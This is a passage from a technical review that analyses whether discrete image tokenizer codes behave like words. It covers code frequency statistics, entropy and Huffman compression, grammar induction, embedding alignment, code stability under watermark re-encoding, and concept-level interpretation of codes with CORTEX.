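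The comparison is less striking when the unit is tokens rather than images. In Chameleon, 100 images contain 102,400 codes, but their Spanish captions contain only about 2,400 words, based on the roughly 24 words per image implied by the totals in the paper's appendix. A codebook also has a fixed number of codes, whereas a language keeps gaining names and other new words. Drawing 102,400 codes uniformly at random from a codebook of 8,192 would turn up virtually every code. The early saturation is therefore mostly another result of the codes being used evenly.

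"Almost all" also refers only to codes that the tokenizer uses. The appendix gives the number of bits needed to label every code that occurs in a sample of 500,000. Chameleon needs 12 bits, so its sample contained at most $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ different codes, half the codebook. Stable Diffusion's tokenizer needs 10, so its sample contained at most 1,024 of the 16,384 codes. These limits were the same in all five image collections.

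Apart from the unused codes, image codes recur more often than most words do. A Chameleon image has 1,024 codes, drawn from at most 4,096 in use, so a code in use appears on average at least once every four images. An analyst can therefore collect a thousand occurrences of a typical code from a few thousand images.

By contrast, the number of different pairs of codes, and of different runs of four, grew almost in proportion to the number of images. The researchers also fitted a Yule–Simon process, a model of how word counts arise. At each step, it either introduces a new word, with a probability that falls as the process continues, or repeats an old word, with a probability proportional to how often it has occurred. The model largely fitted Spanish captions but did not fit Chameleon's codes at any run length.

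Zipf-like frequencies would not have shown that the codes are word-like, because a Yule–Simon process generates a power law without giving any word a meaning, and city populations follow power laws too. The absence of such frequencies doesn't show that the codes aren't word-like either, since a language could in principle use all its words equally often and still have a clear meaning for each.

Chan and colleagues also tested the counts against Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many natural datasets begin with 1 and about 5% with 9. The counts for single codes did not follow it. On COCO, apart from an excess of 1s, their first digits clustered around 6, as can happen when most codes have similar counts. The counts for pairs of Chameleon codes followed the law almost exactly, and the researchers suggest that a pair of codes may be more like a word than a single code is.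 The match is weak evidence for that, because first digits carry no information about what the pairs depict.

### How far codes can be compressed

Entropy measures how unpredictable a token is if one knows only how often each type occurs:

$$H = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x)$$

Entropy is highest when all types are equally common. Huffman coding uses uneven frequencies to compress a sequence, giving common types short strings of bits and rare types long ones. Suppose four codes make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of a sequence. Strings of equal length need 2 bits per code, whereas Huffman strings of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits average 1.75, a saving of 12.5%. If all four codes are equally common, Huffman coding saves nothing.

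| | Image codes | Words in captions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of single tokens | 10.7 bits | 8.9 bits |
| Length of equal-length labels | 11.0 bits | 13.8 bits |
| Huffman saving, single tokens | 2.9% | 34.9% |
| Huffman saving, pairs | 3.2% | 16.9% |

On COCO, Huffman coding saved 5.9% for Chameleon's tokenizer but only 0.2% for LlamaGen's, whose codes occur almost equally often.

Chan and colleagues conclude that different images share very little repeated structure and that a grammar of codes is unlikely. Their Huffman coding of single tokens cannot support this, because it depends only on how often each token occurs. If codes 1 to 8,192 always followed one another in numerical order, the sequence would be fully predictable, yet Huffman coding would save nothing. The result for pairs should be sensitive to such regularities, but the sample was too small. A sample of 500,000 pairs has an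 entropy of at most $\log_2 500{,}000 = 18.93$ bits, and Chameleon's pairs on COCO had 18.79. Most of the pairs must have occurred only once, so the sample does not show which pairs are common.

### Why codebooks tend towards even use

Training favors even use of a tokenizer's codes, while no comparable process evens out the frequencies of words in a language. With a fixed number of codes, each choice conveys the most information when all are equally likely. A rare code also does little to improve reconstruction. Moving it to a crowded part of the feature space, where it could take over half the features of a busy code, would usually reduce the total error.

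As the account of codebook training explained, gradient descent often fails to make this move and leaves codes unused. Designers therefore sometimes reward even use directly. Altun, Cakiroglu and colleagues (2026), in *LGQ*, add this term to the training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{div}} = K\sum_k \bar{p}_k^{\,2}$$

Here $\bar{p}_k$ is the average share of code $k$ in a batch of images. For four codes with equal shares, the term equals 1, its lowest value. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it rises to 2.08. In short training runs on ImageNet, removing the term reduced the codes in use from 47.7% to 0.12% (about 20 of 16,384) and made reconstruction much worse.

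Both runs used the same images, so a difference that large in code frequencies can only come from the training objective. Code frequencies also depend on the training objective in other designs. *When Worse is Better* (Ramanujan, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) mentions tokenizers that add an entropy loss to encourage wider use of the codebook. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (2024) lists two versions of VQGAN with 16,384 codes each, one using 11.2% of them on ImageNet and the other 83.1%.

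Image codes can also be used about equally often when the images are very alike. In *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026), two of three tokenizer designs used every code with nearly equal frequency at all three codebook sizes tested. On chest X-rays, one of the two had close to maximum entropy in its code use at each of the 64 grid positions, including the corners, where X-rays differ least. If code frequencies reflected how varied the images are, a few codes should have dominated on chest X-rays.

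Code frequencies are uneven in some codebooks. *Rarity-Aware Discrete Diffusion with Spatially Consistent Decoding for Photo-Realistic Image Super-Resolution* (2026) counted how often the 8,192 codes of the image generator Lumina-DiMOO occurred in about 300,000 image patches. The most common 40% of codes accounted for over 90% of occurrences. An exact Zipf distribution over 8,192 codes would produce about the same share, but so would a codebook in which 44% of the codes were equally common and the rest never occurred. The study describes thousands of codes that appear only sporadically, which suggests that frequencies also vary among the codes that do occur, but it does not fit a power law to the counts.

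Images can yield word-like frequencies when the units are chosen differently. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to the continuous features of a vision model and treated each of the autoencoder's directions as a "visual word". Across seven datasets, the number of images in which each visual word was active roughly followed a power law, with exponents from 1.20 to 2.32, compared with about 1 for text. Fewer than 2% of the visual words were active in more than half the images. The study used a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, which is a lenient test for a power law, and counted images rather than occurrences. Still, its results are evidence against the view that flat frequencies are inherent to images.

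Audio codes lead to a similar conclusion. Park and colleagues ran 13 codecs on three collections of speech, with and without added noise. They calculated redundancy, the proportion by which entropy falls short of its maximum for the codes in use. In clean speech, redundancy averaged 8%, close to the 6% that Huffman coding saved on Chameleon's codes. The type of quantiser accounted for 55% of the variance in entropy, while the choice of speech collection accounted for almost none. Loud white noise, a drastic change to the input, raised average redundancy to 27%. All three collections were speech, however, and images may well vary more.

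### Testing for a grammar

A grammar describes the rules for word order in a language. A context-free grammar consists of rules that replace one symbol with others, for example a sentence with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, until only words are left. In a probabilistic grammar each rule has a probability, so the grammar also predicts which sequences are likely. Chan and colleagues trained such grammars on image codes and on captions without supplying any rules. The researchers used a neural version, in which the rule probabilities can vary from one sequence to the next.

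Perplexity measures how uncertain the grammar's predictions are. A perplexity of 25 means that predicting each token is as uncertain as choosing among 25 equally likely options. On COCO, the perplexity was 671.9 for image codes, 25.2 for English captions and 24.7 for German ones. For image codes from the other image collections, it ranged from 595 to 739.

The paper also reports that training reduced perplexity by 95.8% for COCO codes and 99.6% for English. The reduction for codes mostly reflects the unused part of the codebook. A final value of 671.9 after a 95.8% reduction implies a starting value of about 16,000, or roughly one option for each of the 16,384 codes. The appendix gives the entropy of these codes as 9.74 bits, a perplexity of $2^{9.74} \approx 855$. A model using only code frequencies would therefore reach 855, and the grammar improved on that by about a fifth. For German,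 the same calculation gives 407 from word frequencies alone, and the grammar reached 24.7. These two German figures are only roughly comparable, because the grammar seems to have used a smaller vocabulary than the entropy calculation.

The setup made it difficult to find a grammar of images. The memory these grammars need grows with the cube of the sequence length, so the researchers applied Stable Diffusion's tokenizer to crops of 64×64 pixels, which they say gives 32 codes per image. This tokenizer assigns one code to every 8×8 pixels, so each crop should have $8 \times 8 = 64$ codes. The totals in the appendix imply about 33 codes per image, so the analysis apparently included only about half of each grid. Even a full crop would cover too little of most photographs to show how objects are arranged in a scene. Reading the codes row by row also separates vertical neighbours, and the links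 between them cross, which a context-free grammar cannot represent directly. The researchers suggest trying grammars that allow such crossings.

The grammars produced trees for codes that were about as tall as those for captions and somewhat more balanced. But a grammar of this kind builds a tree for any sequence it can generate, including a random one, so similar trees do not show that codes have a syntax.

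A transformer can learn dependencies that a context-free grammar cannot. In *Taming the Entropy Cliff*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one on ImageNet to predict image codes from a codebook of 16,384. Between positions 3 and 16, its predictions had an average entropy of 13.5 bits, close to the 14 bits for equally likely codes, so the earlier codes did little to narrow down the next one. Their tokenizer produces a sequence of 256 codes that are not tied to fixed regions of the image, so the figure may not apply to Chameleon's grid.

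The same study shows why counting sequences of codes works so badly. Identifying one of the 1.28 million training images takes 20.3 bits, and two codes can hold up to 28 bits, so the first two codes were already unique for 96.6% of the images. The first image code used 97.1% of its capacity, compared with 60.5% for the first token of text from the LAMBADA dataset. An analyst can collect many sentences with the same opening to see how context changes the meaning of a word, but two images almost never begin with the same few codes.

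How predictable image codes are also depends partly on how the tokenizer is designed. Ramanujan and colleagues trained a small transformer alongside a tokenizer to predict each feature from the ones before it, and penalised the tokenizer when the predictions were poor. Reconstruction became slightly worse (FID rose from 2.21 to 2.36), but models trained on the new codes reached the same image quality with 1.5 to 2.5 times less computation because the codes were easier to predict.

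### Comparing the geometry of codes and languages

Word embeddings place words that occur in similar contexts near one another, because such words tend to have similar meanings. Chan and colleagues trained one type of word embedding, GloVe, on image codes and on captions to see whether the resulting clouds of points had similar shapes. They reduced each cloud to 256 cluster centres, then used Procrustes analysis to shift, scale and rotate one set of centres to match another as closely as possible. The remaining distance measured the mismatch.

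According to the abstract, image codes align with natural languages, but significantly less than natural languages align with each other. The average distances on COCO do not bear this out:

| | To natural languages | To other image tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 0.965 | 0.977 |
| Stable Diffusion, 256-pixel crops | 0.965 | 0.979 |
| Stable Diffusion, 64-pixel crops | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| VQGAN trained on ImageNet | 0.967 | 0.979 |
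| Natural languages | 0.965 | 0.967 |

By one measure, Chameleon's codes were as close to natural languages as natural languages were to one another. The finding that image codes are closer to languages than to other image codes rests on differences of about 0.01, smaller than the reported spread of about 0.015 in the distances between tokenizers. By a second measure, the Hausdorff distance, Chameleon's codes were closer to natural languages (6.56) than those languages were to each other (9.43). The language nearest to Chameleon's codes was Norwegian by one measure and Korean by the other.

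The most likely explanation is that the method detects very little. The COCO captions in different languages are translations of the same sentences, so their embeddings should align well, yet the distances between them are as large as the other distances. Procrustes analysis compares corresponding points, but the paper doesn't describe a way to match cluster centres between languages. If the pairs are arbitrary, even two copies of the same language could look unrelated. The experiment therefore provides no evidence either way about whether image codes are arranged like words.

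### Do codes track objects or their parts?

One experiment in the paper concerns content directly. The SPIN dataset has 10,387 images with labels for whole objects, their parts and their sub-parts, such as a car, its wheel and the tyre. Chan and colleagues counted how often each code occurred together with each label and calculated three measures:

- Part purity: for each code, the share of its most common label, averaged over codes. A high value means that a code usually goes with one label.
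- Visual-token purity: for each label, the share of its most common code, averaged over labels. A high value means that a label usually goes with one code.
- Part-normalised mutual information: the percentage of the uncertainty about the label that disappears once the code is known.

For Chameleon, part purity was 2.5% for wholes, 4.4% for parts and 1.7% for sub-parts. Visual-token purity was 0.14% for parts, and knowing the code removed 0.26% of the uncertainty about the part. All five tokenizers had their highest purity for parts, so the researchers conclude that codes mainly represent parts of objects.

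The number of labels could produce the same pattern. If there are $k$ labels, the most common one must have a share of at least $1/k$. The paper lists 34 categories of part and 203 of sub-part, so purity cannot fall below about 2.9% for parts or 0.5% for sub-parts. For wholes it mentions 11 broad categories, which would make the minimum 9.1%, but the reported values start at 2.3%, so the test must have used at least 43 finer labels. Parts therefore had the fewest labels and the highest minimum. The paper gives no chance levels to correct for this, but the speech experiment of van den Oord and colleagues included a comparison with random codes.

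Chance also inflates purity when codes are rare. Someone who tosses a coin three times gets the same face at least twice, a "purity" of two thirds or more, but after a thousand tosses the share will be close to one half. The number of codes per image and the limits on codes in use give a rough minimum for how often each tokenizer's codes occur in SPIN:

| Tokenizer | Average occurrences per code, at least | Part purity | Uncertainty about parts removed |
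|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 160 | 7.0% | 4.49% |
| Stable Diffusion, 64-pixel crops | 330 | 5.7% | 1.76% |
| Chameleon | 2,600 | 4.4% | 0.26% |
| VQGAN trained on ImageNet | 5,200 | 4.4% | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion, 256-pixel crops | 10,400 | 4.2% | 0.12% |

Tokenizers whose codes occur fewer times score better. Stable Diffusion's tokenizer appears in the ranking at two crop sizes and scores much better with the smaller crops, although these contain less of each image. The ranking may therefore reflect sample size more than what the codes represent.

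A code could have low purity even if it represented something specific, because the labels apply to whole images. If a photograph contains a wheel, every one of its 1,024 Chameleon codes counts as occurring with "wheel", including the codes for sky and road. A code that appeared only on wheels would also count towards every other part in those photographs, so its purity would be far below 100%. Its visual-token purity would be low as well, since wheels fill only a small part of most images. SPIN includes the outline of every part, so the researchers could have given each code the label of the object in its own region of the image. That would have tested whether a code occurs on wheels, rather than anywhere in photographs that contain a wheel.

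## What does a code stand for, alone and in combination?

The SPIN test gave every code the labels of the whole photograph, so it could not show what any single code stands for. An analyst can investigate this more directly by looking at the patches that receive a code, decoding the code on its own, or swapping it for another code in a real image. Such experiments show that many codes have near-duplicates and that the same content often receives different codes. Codes are easier to interpret in groups, but the groups researchers have found represent whole concepts, such as "candle", and do not show what each code means.

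### Three ways to inspect one code

A patch gallery collects the image regions that share a code, much as a text search finds every occurrence of a word. The analyst runs the tokenizer on many images, cuts out the region behind each occurrence of the code, and displays the cut-outs side by side. In *Augmenting Vision Language Pretraining by Learning Codebook with Visual Semantics*, Guo, Duan and colleagues (2022) made galleries for eight randomly chosen codes from a codebook of about 3,000 and report that the patches of each code shared a pattern. Choosing at random guards against showing only the best cases, but eight codes are less than 0.3% of the codebook, and the researchers judged the patterns by eye. They also trained the codebook together with captions, which may make it easier to interpret than one trained only to reconstruct images.

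A gallery shows which patches the encoder groups together, but not why. Patches of clear sky share a colour, a smooth texture and usually a position near the top of the picture, and the code might depend on any of these. People also find patterns easily, so the analyst needs a second gallery of randomly chosen patches for comparison. If a third of all patches in the collection show sky, a few sky patches under code 417 are little evidence that the code stands for sky.

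To see what the decoder does with a single code, such as code 417, an analyst can fill the whole grid with it, or place it in the middle of a uniform background, and decode the grid. But the decoder learned from the grids of real images, where a single code rarely fills the frame. Its output for such an unusual grid may be weak evidence of what the code contributes to a photograph. The background is not neutral either, because it is made of another code, which the decoder combines with 417.

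Substitution keeps a real image as the background. The analyst encodes a photograph, replaces code $a$ at one position with code $b$, and decodes both versions. If $D$ is the decoder and $c$ stands for all the other codes in the grid, the effect of the swap is

$$\Delta = D(c, b) - D(c, a)$$

This effect depends on $c$, so the analyst has to repeat the swap in many images before drawing a general conclusion. It also depends on both $a$ and $b$, so a swap between codes 417 and 9,002 shows how they differ but doesn't fully show what 417 stands for.

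All three methods examine only the tokenizer. A transformer that takes the codes as input does not receive the decoded picture, and it may process two codes differently even if they decode to the same thing.

### Codes that decode to almost the same picture

Codes with similar codebook vectors can be nearly interchangeable. Guo, Zhang and Shieh (2025), in *Improving Autoregressive Image Generation through Coarse-to-Fine Token Prediction*, tested this on LlamaGen, whose tokenizer has 16,384 codes. They grouped the codes by vector similarity into 2,048 clusters, an average of eight per cluster. They then had LlamaGen generate images as grids of codes, replaced every code with a random one from the same cluster, and decoded the new grids. The images kept their structure, content and quality, and only small details changed.

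Identifying an exact code in this codebook takes 14 bits, and identifying only its cluster takes 11. The other 3 bits made little visible difference in the example images, but the researchers give no similarity scores for the test.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report such scores for VQGAN in *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction*. For each code, they ranked all the others by the distance between codebook vectors. They then replaced an image's codes with neighbours of a given rank and compared the decoded result with the original photograph. The table gives the difference as squared pixel error and as LPIPS, a perceptual distance of the kind used to train VQGAN. Lower values mean greater similarity.

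| Codes in the grid | Squared error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder's own choice | 0.076 | 55.8 |
| Neighbours of rank 12 | 0.104 | 66.4 |

The swap added 0.028 to the tokenizer's existing squared error of 0.076, an increase of 37%, and raised LPIPS by 19%. Hu and colleagues describe images with neighbours below about rank 12 as nearly identical to the source. But rank is only a loose guide to similarity, because the twelfth-nearest code may be very close in a crowded part of the codebook and far away in a sparse one.

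Arbitrary swaps do more damage. In *Unified Multivariate Gaussian Mixture for Efficient Neural Image Compression* (2022), researchers changed 15% of an image's codes at random. The decoded pictures had visible artefacts, and their structural similarity score, where higher is better, fell from 14.33 to 8.83. This was a compression model with a different design from VQGAN, so the two models' figures are not comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that codes differ in content, but only slightly between close neighbours.

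Both 2025 studies used the redundancy to improve image generators. Hu and colleagues added a training loss that rewards a model for predicting the right cluster even when it picks the wrong code, and reached the same image quality in half the training time. Guo, Zhang and Shieh trained one model to predict only which of 512 clusters each position belongs to, and a second model to predict all the exact codes in one step. This improved the smallest LlamaGen's FID from 5.46 to 4.15. The improvement is weaker evidence of redundancy than the swaps, because the second model added 343 million parameters to a first model of 87 million.

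The effect of swapping one code for another also depends on how the decoder was trained. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) presents a procedure that replaces some codes with near neighbours while the tokenizer trains, to prepare the decoder for a generator's mistakes. A decoder that learns to tolerate these replacements produces even more similar images from neighbouring codes.

When several codes are near-duplicates, a gallery for one of them misses many of the relevant patches, as in the earlier example of sky. The analyst can collect the rest by treating the cluster of near-duplicates as one type. However, a transformer with its own embedding table has to learn that these codes are interchangeable.

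Text also has near-duplicates, such as "colour" and "color", but swapping closely related words often changes the meaning of a sentence, as when "Monday" becomes "Tuesday". Swapping neighbouring image codes might be just as harmful in small print, where a slight change to a stroke can turn a 3 into an 8. Guo, Zhang and Shieh used a generator trained on ImageNet, whose photographs contain little small print, so their examples do not test this.

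### One piece of content, several codes

Some of the best measurements of consistent encoding come from research on watermarks, hidden signals that identify an image as AI-generated. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, placed such a signal in a generator's choice of codes. To detect it, one has to encode the finished image and recover the same codes. They therefore measured how often this works. If $s_i$ is the code that the generator chose at position $i$ and $s'_i$ is the code after decoding and re-encoding, the share of matches among $T$ positions is

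$$\mathrm{TM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[s_i = s'_i]$$

For 1,000 images from the original VQGAN transformer, with a codebook of 16,384, only 66% of the codes survived. In the same test on 1,000 texts from Llama 3.1, 99.5% of the tokens did. The researchers also altered the images before encoding them again:

| Change to the image | Codes that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
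| Strong JPEG compression | 31% |
| Blur | 26% |
| Added noise | 17% |
| Doubled brightness | 11% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 2% |
| Horizontal flip | 1% |
| Crop | 1% |

The last three rows are weak evidence about whether content keeps its code. A flip moves the left side of the picture to the right, and the formula compares codes position by position, so even a perfectly consistent tokenizer would score badly. Those rows are more useful as a rough baseline for how often two codes match by accident. The 17% of codes that survived noise is well above that baseline of 1% or 2%, but five out of six codes still changed while the picture remained recognisable.

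The 66% for unaltered images may also be lower than it would be for photographs, because a generator can produce combinations of codes that the encoder never would, and the tokenizer's training data contain no decoded images. Jovanović and colleagues raised the match above 80% for most images by retraining the decoder and a copy of the encoder, without changing the codebook. The instability therefore depends partly on how well the encoder and decoder fit together. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) independently reports that re-encoded sequences often differ from the generated ones.

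Percentages of this kind are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), an image's codes overlapped by 69.6% with those of a copy with mild noise and a small masked area, but they also overlapped by 41.5% with those of an unrelated image.

Geometry explains why small changes matter so much. Suppose a feature $z$ gets code $a$, and $b$ is another code. The distance from $z$ to the boundary between them is

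$$m = \frac{\|z - e_b\|^2 - \|z - e_a\|^2}{2\,\|e_a - e_b\|}$$

In the earlier four-code example, the feature (0.4, 0.2) has squared distances of 0.20 to code 0 and 0.40 to code 1, and these codes are 1 apart, so $m = 0.1$. A disturbance that moves the feature more than 0.1 towards code 1 changes its code. For a feature exactly on its code, $m$ is half the distance to the neighbouring code. Crowded codebooks therefore have small margins, and the codes most likely to replace one another are near-duplicates.

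*ClusterMark* (2025) confirms this last point. Its watermark relies on clusters of similar codes because, after blur or another disturbance, a code is more likely to stay in the same cluster than to remain unchanged. Clusters are therefore useful to an analyst both because they combine near-duplicates and because they are more stable than single codes.

Moving an object can change its codes as well. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration into Translation-Equivariant Image Quantization*, point out that VQGAN can give identical patches different codes at different places in an image. The encoder repeatedly reduces the resolution of its features, and which details survive depends on how they line up with the coarser grid. This effect, known as aliasing, adds a small error $\epsilon$ to the feature:

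$$z_2 = z_1 + \epsilon$$

Shin and colleagues widened the margins, rather than removing the error, by adding a penalty that pushes the codebook vectors towards right angles with one another. On images of coloured digits, the tokenizer then used 14 codes, down from 252. A transformer trained on these codes drew the requested digit correctly 93.1% of the time, up from 81.2%. The researchers attribute this improvement to the more consistent codes.

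The method loses detail. The perceptual error rose from 0.0036 to 0.0048 for digits and nearly doubled, from 0.0108 to 0.0198, for images of clothing. Geometry also limits the method. Chameleon's codebook vectors have 256 dimensions, so at most 256 of them can be at right angles to one another, far fewer than its 8,192 codes.

Quantisation can even make a network more stable. *Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation* (2022) reports that the quantised features of a network for outlining structures in medical images hardly varied under noise of up to 30%. That network was trained to produce outlines, so it did not have to preserve fine texture. A tokenizer for general photographs has to record the small differences in brightness and texture that noise changes. Stability also depends on the tokenizer's design. In *Tokenize Image as a Set* (2025), a tokenizer whose codes describe the image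 as a whole kept more of its codes unchanged under noise than VQGAN did.

### How the surroundings affect a code

Identical patches can receive different codes because VQGAN's encoder also takes in their surroundings. Neighbouring positions in its final grid are 16 pixels apart. A 3×3 convolution at this resolution combines a position with its eight neighbours, so the resulting feature depends on at least 48×48 pixels. A second such convolution extends this to at least 80×80 pixels, which is 25 times the area of the code's own 16×16 region. The attention layer then brings in the rest of the image.

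A patch gallery may leave out the part of the image that determined the code. Larger crops would help, but they would also include much that had no influence on the code.

The decoder also combines each code with its neighbours, so the same code might produce a smooth surface or the edge of a leaf, depending on the codes around it. One could measure how surroundings affect encoding by pasting the same patch into many photographs, aligned with the grid, and counting how many different codes it receives. For decoding, one could insert the same code into many grids and measure how much the pixels at its position vary. The watermark experiments do not separate these effects from the noise that decoding introduces.

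Some tokenizers don't tie codes to regions of the image at all. TiTok represents an image of 256×256 pixels as a sequence of as few as 32 codes, each of which can carry information about the whole image. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) cites an analysis in which individual positions in such a sequence tracked properties such as blur, lighting and sharpness. Code 417 could then concern lighting at one position and sharpness at another. An analyst therefore has to study each pairing of code and position separately, which leaves fewer examples of each.

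### Codes in a game-playing agent

*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch et al., 2024) tested whether a code stands for similar content each time it occurs. The paper studied IRIS, an agent that learns to play a game by predicting what will happen next. IRIS converts each frame of the game into codes from a codebook of 512, and a transformer predicts the codes of later frames. The game was Crafter, which is similar to Minecraft and involves survival in a world where materials such as grass, water and stone recur constantly.

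The researchers trained the agent and collected 127,434 steps of play from 714 games. To locate the part of the frame that corresponded to each code, they used Grad-CAM, which combines a network's activations with its gradients to produce a heatmap of influential regions. They applied it to the codes entering the decoder, one code at a time. They discarded about 90% of the heatmaps because they were entirely zero. The remaining 205,231 covered 477 of the 512 codes. From each heatmap, they cut out the strongly highlighted regions.

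They compared the cut-outs using features from ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs. For each code, they averaged the features of its cut-outs and measured how similar each cut-out was to this average, with random cut-outs as the baseline. Most codes scored only slightly above the baseline, but a handful stood out. Code 46, for example, consistently highlighted the numbers in the player's inventory, while a few others mainly highlighted grass, water or stone. Even these codes had exceptions, and the cut-outs for some codes formed several separate groups, like the different senses of a word.

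Pairs of codes looked clearer than single codes. When codes 344 and 424 appeared in the same frame, each highlighted very similar content every time, but all of these frames came from one game whose successive frames are nearly identical. This pair and the next most frequent one each appeared in only about 0.1% of frames. Eaton and colleagues conclude that the codes are inconsistent, that objects are not guaranteed to have their own codes, and that quantisation alone does not make a model interpretable.

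The measurements have weaknesses that could hide some consistency. Nine tenths of the heatmaps dropped out, and those that remained may not be typical. ResNet50 was trained on photographs and may not distinguish a game's simple graphics well. Random cut-outs from Crafter also resemble one another, because grass or water fills much of many frames, so a code that stands for grass might not beat the baseline.

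The numbers come from one agent with a small codebook and should not be generalized to Chameleon or Emu3. The researchers' explanation applies more broadly. IRIS's tokenizer is trained to reconstruct the whole frame from all the codes together, and its encoder is deep enough for every feature to depend on the entire frame. Neither the training nor the encoder favours one code per object, and the same is true of VQGAN. Crafter should also have been an easy case, since its world has far fewer kinds of things than photographs do.

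### CORTEX: explaining a concept by a set of codes

Sets of codes may be easier to interpret than single codes. In *Tokenize Image as a Set*, images that shared several particular codes also shared visible content, such as dogs, birds or marine scenes. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) search for such sets systematically in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*. Their method, CORTEX, starts with a user-chosen concept and looks for the codes that characterise it.

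The first step is to train a classifier that recognises concepts from grids of codes. The researchers generated over a million images with VQGAN, covering the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and kept the grid behind each image. Every grid has 16×16 positions, and the classifier receives the codebook vector of 256 numbers at each one. If $E$ is this array of numbers, the classifier $f$ returns a probability for each concept:

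$$p = f(E)$$

The best of three versions, a convolutional network, classified 53.1% of the images correctly and had the right category among its top five predictions for 77.7%. With 1,000 categories, random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so a grid of codes contains a good deal of information about what the image shows. Some of the errors may come from generated images that do not clearly show the requested category.

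The second step is to calculate which positions in the grid matter for a concept $y$. CORTEX takes the gradient of the concept's probability with respect to $E$, which measures how much a small change to each number would affect the probability. It repeats this for $N$ copies of the grid with random noise $\epsilon_l$ added, and averages the results:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \nabla_E\, f_y(E + \epsilon_l)$$

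Each position $j$ now has 256 gradient values. Its token importance score is the largest of them, ignoring the sign:

$$\mathrm{TIS}_j = \max_{1 \le k \le 256} |S_{k,j}|$$

To move from single images to a concept, the researchers took the 20 highest-scoring codes in each training image of a category and kept the 100 that appeared most often. Some of these codes repeatedly fell on recognisable features, such as the red crown of the black grouse or the flames of candles. These are the most word-like examples in the study, but each comes from images of a single category, so they do not show whether the grouse code also appears on other objects, such as tomatoes.

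The sets suggest that most codes are not specific to one concept. With 1,000 categories and 100 codes per category, the sets have 100,000 entries in total. The codebook has 16,384 codes, so the average code belongs to about six sets, or more if VQGAN leaves some codes unused and we count only the rest.

### What masking the selected codes shows

Yang and colleagues tested whether the sets capture the concepts by blanking out the regions of test images where the 100 selected codes occurred, then running four independent classifiers on the results. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 most frequent codes of each category. The selected codes from the convolutional version covered about 42 of the 256 positions on average, and the frequent codes covered about 64.

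| Independent classifier | Accuracy before masking | Drop with selected codes (points) | Drop with frequent codes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.6% | 45.4 | 42.2 |
| ResNet50 | 56.1% | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.0% | 36.0 | 33.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.0% | 9.5 | 7.3 |

Masking the codes that CORTEX selected hurt all four classifiers' performance more than masking the most frequent codes, although it covered a third less of the image. CORTEX evidently finds regions that matter more for recognition, perhaps because the most frequent codes in pictures of a bird represent the sky or foliage behind it.

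The table also shows that the sets are incomplete as explanations. ViT-B/16 still recognised 49.5% of the images after masking, so the remaining codes contained most of what it needed. The much larger drops for the two ResNets may partly occur because blank squares anywhere in an image disrupt these networks. Masking an equal number of random positions would measure this effect, but the researchers did not do this for the sets of 100 codes. They did include this control in a separate test, where they masked the 5 to 50 highest-scoring positions of individual images, and random masking lowered the probabilities less.

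Masking also removes everything visible in the masked part of the image. If blanking out a bird's head makes the bird unrecognisable, the head was important, whatever codes the tokenizer used for it. The test therefore supports the claim that the selected codes tend to lie on informative regions, but it does not show that any of them would indicate the same concept in another image.

### Searching the codebook

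CORTEX can also look for codes that no existing image contains in that combination. The goal is to find the codes that maximise the classifier's probability for a concept, but the choice of a code is discrete and has no gradient. The researchers therefore gave each position a probability for each of the 16,384 codes and adjusted these probabilities instead. To turn them into a choice, they used the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise $g_i$ to the logarithm of each probability $p_i$ and computes

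$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp the result is, and at low values almost all the weight falls on one code. CORTEX places the winning code in the grid but calculates the gradient from the soft weights, an approximation similar to the straight-through gradient in tokenizer training. The probabilities then change step by step to reduce the loss

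$$L = -f_y(E) + \alpha\,\|E\|^2$$

The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, favours codes with small vectors. A mask can restrict the search to part of the grid, leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

Yang and colleagues tested the search on 500 images of ten bird species arranged in pairs. In each image, they optimised a 4×4 block of codes towards the other species in the pair, decoded the grid and ran the independent classifiers on the resulting picture. ResNet18's average probability for the original species fell from 0.795 to 0.505, and its probability for the target species rose from 0.016 to 0.178. A simpler method, which optimised the vectors freely and rounded them to the nearest codes at the end, raised the target's probability by 0.127, compared with 0.162 for the search.

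A search that maximises a classifier's output can find meaningless patterns that fool it. This is less likely here because the independent classifiers take decoded pixels as input and had no part in the search. Changing sixteen codes can shift what a picture appears to show, but on average it did not turn one bird into another, since the original species remained almost three times as probable as the target. The search also depends on the 240 codes that stay in place, so the sixteen it finds are specific to one image and do not define the species.

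### The "doctor" test

The researchers also used CORTEX to study bias in DALL-E mini, an open text-to-image model. They generated 10,000 images of "a white doctor in the hospital" and 10,000 of "a black doctor in the hospital", and trained a classifier that distinguished the two with 99.95% accuracy. For each group, they selected the ten codes that most often ranked among the 20 highest-scoring in an image. They then generated 2,000 images of "a doctor in the hospital", a prompt that doesn't mention skin colour. The codes for white doctors appeared 8.55 times per image, and those for black doctors 2.32 times.

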